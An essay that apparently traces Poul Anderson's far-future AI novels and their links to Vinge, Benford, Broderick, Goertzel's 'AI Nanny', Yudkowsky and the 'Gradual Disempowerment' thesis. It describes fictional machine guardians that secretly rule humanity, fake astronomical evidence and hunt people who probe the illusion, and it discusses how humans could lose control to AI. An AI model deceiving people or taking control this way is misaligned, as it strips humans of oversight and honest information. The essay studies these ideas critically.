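*Book Review of Genesis* is evidence that Anderson's fiction directly affected one reader's opinions about AI. The blogger had recently read Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), which looks forward to superhuman intelligence and uploaded minds, and calls Anderson's far-future novels "the primary basis for my mistrust" of it. The blogger writes that humans in Anderson's work become little more than domesticated animals, and wonders where Anderson found his ideas, since *Genesis* came out before Kurzweil's book. One source was Moravec, whose work Kurzweil also used. A single blog post cannot show that many readers reacted this way.

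### Later arguments about machine guardians

Writers on AI have argued about similar arrangements, mostly without mentioning Anderson. In *Technological Singularity* (1993), Vinge imagined that if our most extravagant hopes were met, humans would become their own successors, and those who remained unaltered could expect "benign treatment". The essay lists Anderson's "Kings Who Die" among its sources, but that story is about linking a brain to a computer, and Anderson published *The Stars Are Also Fire* a year after the essay. Later proposals and warnings from Eliezer Yudkowsky, Ben Goertzel, and Jan Kulveit and colleagues resemble Anderson's ideas but do not appear to cite him.

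In his best case, Vinge suggests that benign treatment might even give unaltered people the false "appearance of being masters of godlike slaves". Anderson's World Federation is close to this, since it keeps the name and the police of a government while machines make the decisions. Vinge mentions the illusion in passing, but in Anderson's plots somebody has to maintain it, which involves hunting people who investigate it.

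Goertzel, an AI researcher, proposed a guardian with stricter rules in "Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity Until It's Better Understood?" (2012). His AI Nanny would be somewhat more intelligent than humans, control a large force of robots and have access to worldwide surveillance. It would work to abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity, and would block technologies that threatened its mission. It would also be strongly inhibited from doing anything that a large majority of people would oppose if they knew about it in advance. That rule would probably have forbidden the Teramind's invented civilisations. But it might have permitted hiding Proserpina, because the contented majority on Earth did not want to go there and might not have minded if the Lunarians could not go either.

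Anderson's usual solution is to let the dissenters leave. Guthrie's followers go to Alpha Centauri, the Lunarians go to Proserpina, and the people who like the system stay. Yudkowsky, a researcher best known for his warnings about AI risk, gives a reason to think this is not enough. "Amputation of Destiny" (2008) discusses Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, in which people live in luxury alongside enormously more capable machines called Minds and are free to leave. Yudkowsky worries that humans who live beside such minds are no longer the main characters of their own story, however kind the minds are. He therefore preferred that the first superintelligence not be a person, so that humans could grow in their own time without a superior race beside them. If he is right, being free to leave does little for those who stay. Anderson might have accepted that, since his heroes leave and most of humanity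 stays.

An exit also makes it possible to challenge the arrangement. Guthrie can expose the Teramind because he comes from a world it does not control. Goertzel tried to limit the AI Nanny's rule by requiring it to give up power within 200 years, but it would hand over to a more intelligent AI, so people would not regain control. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit and colleagues, suggests why recovering control could be so difficult. Governments and economies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to respond to human wishes and people lose the means to make them respond, even if nobody lies or seizes power. For example, a state that lives on taxes from automated companies can ignore its citizens without losing that revenue.

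That argument also makes giving up control for comfort look worse than it does in Anderson's novels. The dispute there is over whether a pleasant life makes up for lost control, on the assumption that the pleasant life will continue. The cybercosm keeps its subjects comfortable because it wishes them well. Kulveit and colleagues describe a world without such goodwill, where people who have no bargaining power might lose their comfort too.

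It may also be hard to say when people lost control. Letting an AI drive a car is clearly different from letting it govern a country, but a government could delegate one task after another to AI, each for a good reason, until its officials had little left to decide. Anderson's World Federation has reached that point, yet Venator can still deny that the machines control it.

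## Vinge, Benford and the evidence of influence

Anderson could write Venator's arguments for the machines because Venator used to be a man. The Teramind and Gaia are harder to write, because they are supposed to have thoughts that no human author could have. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) suggested that science-fiction writers were the first to feel this problem. They had once put godlike minds millions of years in the future, as Olaf Stapledon did in *Star Maker* (1937). When they looked harder at where technology was heading, they could no longer guess nearly as far ahead, and they felt "an opaque wall across the future".

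Vinge distinguished weakly superhuman minds, which think much as we do but faster, from strongly superhuman ones, which would differ in kind. To illustrate the difference, he asked whether a thousand years of doggy living, in a dog's mind run at very high speed, would add up to any human insight. A novelist can portray a weakly superhuman mind by letting a character work out in a second what took the author a week, but this doesn't work for a strongly superhuman one.

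David Langford, in SF Encyclopedia's *Singularity*, lists several ways to write about a change beyond human understanding. One is to tell the story through someone largely unaffected by it. Anderson did this in *Brain Wave* (1954), where everyone on Earth becomes far more intelligent and part of the story follows a farmhand with an intellectual disability. Another is to skip the event, as Vinge did in *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), whose characters are in suspended time during the crucial years. In *Harvest of Stars*, Anderson mostly keeps the incomprehensible minds in the background. Costikyan, in Reason, thought that without the few obsessive people trying to escape, the novel would have been only a gloomy picture of the future.

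Anderson couldn't do that in *Genesis*, where the machine minds are the main characters, so he openly presents the story as myth. "All is myth and metaphor, beginning with this absurd nomenclature," the narrator says of names such as Alpha and Wayfarer. The narrator explains that such beings had no names and did not hold discussions, and that even "they" is the wrong word for them, but asks us to imagine it anyway.

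### Broderick's review

The Australian novelist and critic Damien Broderick, who had written *The Spike* (1997), a book about the Singularity, doubted that the myth worked. He reviewed *Genesis* for *The New York Review of Science Fiction* and posted the review to the Extropians' mailing list on 29 November (Broderick 2000). He began with the Polish writer Stanislaw Lem, who in 1970 had criticised Stapledon's two-billion-year history of the future. Lem argued that pieces of technical knowledge combine to produce more, so a civilisation learns faster the more it already knows. Continued progress would soon have gone beyond anything an artist could imagine, so Stapledon made his civilisations collapse repeatedly, which Lem found implausible. Broderick credited Lem with reaching Vinge's idea first, including the image of a horizon past which nobody can see.

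*Genesis* is bolder than Stapledon's books by Lem's standard, because its machines go on learning for a billion years even though humanity dies out. The speed of light slows the galactic brain, but it doesn't stop an individual node from becoming incomprehensible to us.

Lem also noticed that the sky shows no trace of anyone else's engineering, although a universe full of exponentially growing civilisations ought to show plenty. Broderick had reservations about the conclusion Lem drew from this but admired the leap. Anderson used the same puzzle in the plot of *The Fleet of Stars*, where the Teramind fakes evidence of ancient machine civilisations. There is no sign that he got it from Lem, and by the 1990s many scientists and science-fiction writers were discussing it.

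Broderick compared the original *Genesis* novella with Greg Egan's "Wang's Carpets", which appeared in a competing anthology and may have overshadowed it. Egan later built the novel *Diaspora* (1997) around that story, and Broderick called it probably the most rigorous posthuman science fiction yet published. *Diaspora* opens with a long, nearly technical account of how a software mind develops from a seed and becomes self-aware. Egan wants readers to follow the mechanism, whereas Anderson keeps reminding them that nothing happened quite as he tells it. Broderick thought that readers who know Brannock and Laurinda are copies in a simulation inside an allegory might stop caring about them. He allowed that Anderson may succeed as well as anyone could at an impossible task, then added, "I suspect he does not, however." The fault might not be Anderson's, because it may take a whole culture to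 sustain such myths.

Publishers Weekly (2000) had praised the same method as "humanizing the inhuman". Both reviewers have a point, because the love story gives readers two people to care about but tells them little about how Gaia thinks. They learn more from Anderson's account of how the nodes are organised, with minds that divide for a task and then merge again. In 1993 Vinge had expected something similar of strongly superhuman minds, and asked what would happen when pieces of a self could be copied and merged, and when a self could grow or shrink to suit the problem it was working on. A writer can apparently describe how such a mind is put together without knowing what it would be like to be one.

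### What Vinge took from Anderson

Anderson published the first version of *Genesis* two years after Vinge's essay, so if either borrowed that idea from the other, Anderson did. Vinge's acknowledged debts to Anderson are for other ideas. His essay lists "Kings Who Die" among its thirty sources and cites it, with his own "Bookworm, Run!" (1966), for a single sentence about science fiction's old dream of linking brains directly to computers. Vinge (2005) cited the story again in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, with a note calling it "the earliest story I know" about amplifying intelligence in this way.

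That citation is narrow, but its subject mattered to Vinge. He thought intelligence amplification would be an easier way to reach superhuman intelligence than pure AI, because it starts from minds that already work. He had also hoped it would be safer. By the end of the 1993 essay he was less sure, since the first amplified people might form a sinister elite and would still have instincts that evolved for deadly competition. In 2005 he still found the approach attractive, partly because it might let researchers keep up with events as the runaway began.

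Vinge does not credit Anderson with the Singularity itself. Among those who saw the upheaval approaching between the 1960s and the 1980s, his essay lists the physicist Hannes Alfvén, for a novel, Greg Bear, for "Blood Music", and Vinge himself. He leaves out Anderson, although he obviously knew his work. *Brain Wave* was already old by then, but in it a natural event makes people cleverer, and for Vinge the cause had to be technology.

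*Brain Wave* may also have contributed to Vinge's *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992). In Anderson's novel, Earth has spent millions of years inside a field that slows nerve cells, and when it leaves the field every brain speeds up. John Clute, in the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, says that Vinge would "exploit and expand" this concept in his own novel. The encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor* explains that Vinge's galaxy consists of four concentric Zones of Thought, each with its own limits. Superhuman minds cannot exist in the Slow Zone, and any that strayed into it would die, shut down or become stupid.

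The two devices are alike, but Anderson removes a limit to explore what very clever people would do, while Vinge imposes one so that ordinary people still have something to do. Vinge's limit lets him write a space adventure in a universe that also contains gods. He had read Anderson closely and probably borrowed the device, but that is Clute's judgement, and Vinge does not acknowledge the debt in the essay or the 2005 talk.

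Vinge was much more forthcoming about style. He dedicated *A Deepness in the Sky* (1999) to Anderson, as he confirmed when Prometheus (1999), the newsletter of the Libertarian Futurist Society, interviewed him that November. He called Anderson "a great influence on my writing" and said he used to take Anderson's sentences and paragraphs apart to see how they worked. He also passed on to other writers Anderson's advice to appeal to three senses in every paragraph. On politics, he compared the Qeng Ho, the novel's interstellar traders, with the Polesotechnic League, the merchants' association in Anderson's earlier space stories. None of this concerns machine minds, so the dedication isn't evidence that Vinge got his ideas about superintelligence from Anderson.

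### Benford's machines

Benford edited *Far Futures* (1995), the anthology in which the *Genesis* novella first appeared. Elisabeth Carey, reviewing the novel for the New England Science Fiction Association, noted that the novella makes up more than half of it and thought the added material offered little that was new. The anthology also included a novella by Greg Bear, Anderson's son-in-law.

Benford's machine minds are very different from Anderson's. His six Galactic Center novels, from *In the Ocean of Night* (1977) to *Sailing Bright Eternity* (1995), concern a machine civilisation hostile to organic life. By *Great Sky River* (1987), the last people on the planet Snowglade live as scavengers, and the machines treat them much like vermin. One machine, the Mantis, takes an interest in humans, but only as material for its art. The humans see its work but can make little sense of its taste.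 This is another way around Vinge's wall, because readers can understand what the Mantis does to its victims without understanding the Mantis itself.

Unlike Anderson's guardians, the machines on Snowglade offer people nothing in return for their freedom, so nobody there has to ask whether machine rule is worth the loss. Benford's people also carry recordings of dead ancestors in implanted chips and can call on them for advice. The living person is normally in charge, though the fuller recordings, which Benford calls Aspects, can sometimes try to take over. In Anderson's novels, the greater mind usually contains the stored human, as the cybercosm contains Venator.

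Anderson also used the word "aspect" for a part of a mind, eight years after *Great Sky River*, but the word is common enough that the two writers could have chosen it independently. *Genesis* cannot have been the model for Benford's machines, because Benford had established them well before Anderson published it. Benford contributed a story to *Multiverse* (2014), a collection in Anderson's honour, but this is evidence of affection and respect, not that Anderson influenced his writing about AI.

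### What Anderson took from others

Anderson did not claim to have invented uploading. In Locus' *Poul Anderson* (1997), he described the idea of copying at least the basic aspects of a personality into a machine program as "not original with me of course". Broderick says that Anderson knew Moravec's forecasts and had built them gracefully into *Genesis*. He mentions Moravec's *Robot*, but that book came out in 1999, four years after the novella. Anything Anderson took from Moravec for the novella must have come from earlier work, most likely *Mind Children*.

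Vinge's essay also cites *Mind Children*, for the steady improvement of computer hardware and an estimate of when it would match the brain, and two works on surviving to the end of the universe. Freeman Dyson had argued in 1979 that life in an ever-expanding universe could make a finite store of energy last for ever by thinking more and more slowly. John Barrow and Frank Tipler's *The Anthropic Cosmological Principle* (1986) considered a collapsing universe, where an infinite amount of thinking might fit into the last moments. The sophotects of *The Stars Are Also Fire* have a plan for each kind of universe. Anderson had presumably read these authors or an account of their work.

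These shared sources make it hard to identify Anderson's influence from ideas alone. A transhumanist of the 1990s who believed in uploading, backups and minds that outlive the stars could have found all of it in Moravec, Dyson and Tipler without reading a novel. The politics is more Anderson's own, though he told Locus that he was consciously following Robert Heinlein in valuing the individual. He also said he distrusted "large, encompassing systems", partly because of history and partly because of chaos theory. Presumably he meant that nobody can predict a complicated society well enough to run it.

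### Transhumanist readers

The clearest case of influence is the novelist John C. Wright. In his blog post on *Harvest of Stars*, he urges readers of his own far-future fiction to read that book and *The Stars Are Also Fire*, and says they will like Anderson better. He thinks Anderson wrote the book that the cyberpunk authors should have written. Wright admits to copying Anderson, and the copying is easy to see in *The Golden Age* (2002), where he calls his benevolent artificial intelligences Sophotechs and his hero wants to leave a comfortable solar system for the stars. Readers who met these ideas in Wright's work were getting some of them indirectly from Anderson.

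Transhumanists' own reading lists, however, are evidence against Anderson's influence. Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote the 2008 roadmap to brain emulation, was asked on the Extropians' mailing list for posthuman science fiction. Sandberg (1998) suggested Egan, Vinge, Bear, Stapledon and four others, but not Anderson, although all four Harvest of Stars novels were out by then. The much longer *Transhumanist Reading*, on his Transhuman Page, calls Vinge "a favorite of many transhumanists" and includes Lem and Iain M. Banks, but not Anderson. Nanotechnology Now's *Extropian & Transhumanist Books* also omits him. The only Anderson it lists is Walter Truett Anderson, a writer on evolution and technology.

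Anderson's dislike of where technology was taking people does not explain his omission well, since Sandberg's page recommends Mark Dery's critique of cyberculture as a tonic. His age does not explain it well either, since Sandberg lists the older Stapledon. Perhaps people who had just discovered Egan saw Anderson as a writer of traditional space adventures. Well-known authors were evidently easy to leave out, as Sandberg's two lists also omit Benford, and Nanotechnology Now includes only his *Chiller*, a thriller about freezing the dead that he published under another name.

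The lists are also a limited sample. Sandberg offered his 1998 suggestions as a possible start to a list and linked to longer ones by other people. Sarah Marr's list drew on contributions from subscribers to the transhumanist and Extropian mailing lists and, according to Marr (1997), covered more than fifty authors. Richard Johnson's Extropian list is dated September 1992, too early to include any of the Harvest of Stars books. An author whom Sandberg left out could still have had many readers among the Extropians.

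At least one of Anderson's readers worked on AI risk. Broderick posted his review in reply to Atkins (2000), who had written earlier that day that she was halfway through *Genesis* and "very amazed" by its story. Sabine Atkins was a member of the Extropy Institute and a director of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which she had founded that year with her husband Brian and Eliezer Yudkowsky. The institute later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the first organisations devoted to the dangers of superhuman AI. Her message shows that someone at the centre of that field read Anderson with enthusiasm, but not that he changed her views.

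Novels did circulate in this group. Atkins (2002) wrote that she was hurrying through Karl Schroeder's *Ventus* so that she could lend it to Yudkowsky, her neighbour. Her message is not evidence that he read *Genesis*, however.

### Stories as evidence

Yudkowsky later gave a reason to be wary of any such influence. In "The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence" (2007) he complained that discussions of AI kept starting from films such as *The Terminator* and *The Matrix*. People know that these films are invented, but they still start from them and ask how the real future might differ. Yudkowsky objected that nothing justifies starting from a film. A storyteller has to fill in every detail, even where a forecaster could say "I don't know", and each added detail makes the whole less probable. If a plot depends on five independent guesses, each 80 per cent likely to be right,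 the chance that all five are right is only about a third. He thought the worst effect was that people who borrow someone else's imagination stop using their own.

This applies to *Genesis* as much as to *The Terminator*. Anderson was careful with his science, but he also needed a conflict. A Gaia who explained herself to the other nodes and then rescued the Earth would not have given him one, so her secrecy is no evidence that a real guardian would keep secrets.

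Wei Dai, a computer engineer who often wrote on the same site about AI and decision theory, replied in "Fictional Evidence vs. Fictional Insight" (2010). Dai accepted that fiction provides little evidence about the world but argued that it can provide insight. A novel can suggest a possibility the reader had not considered, which the reader can then judge by ordinary argument. This seems right, and it suits Anderson's better ideas. Someone who has read *The Fleet of Stars* may think to ask whether a kindly guardian that controls the telescopes would invent a discovery to keep people at home, but the answer has to come from facts about the guardian and its telescopes. Vinge's citations of "Kings Who Die" are harmless on this view because he uses the story to record who thought of an idea, never as a reason to expect it to come true.

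*Book Review of Genesis* is a more doubtful case because it challenges Kurzweil's forecast mainly on the basis of Anderson's novels. The novels raise a fair question for Kurzweil, but Anderson's answer is also a guess.
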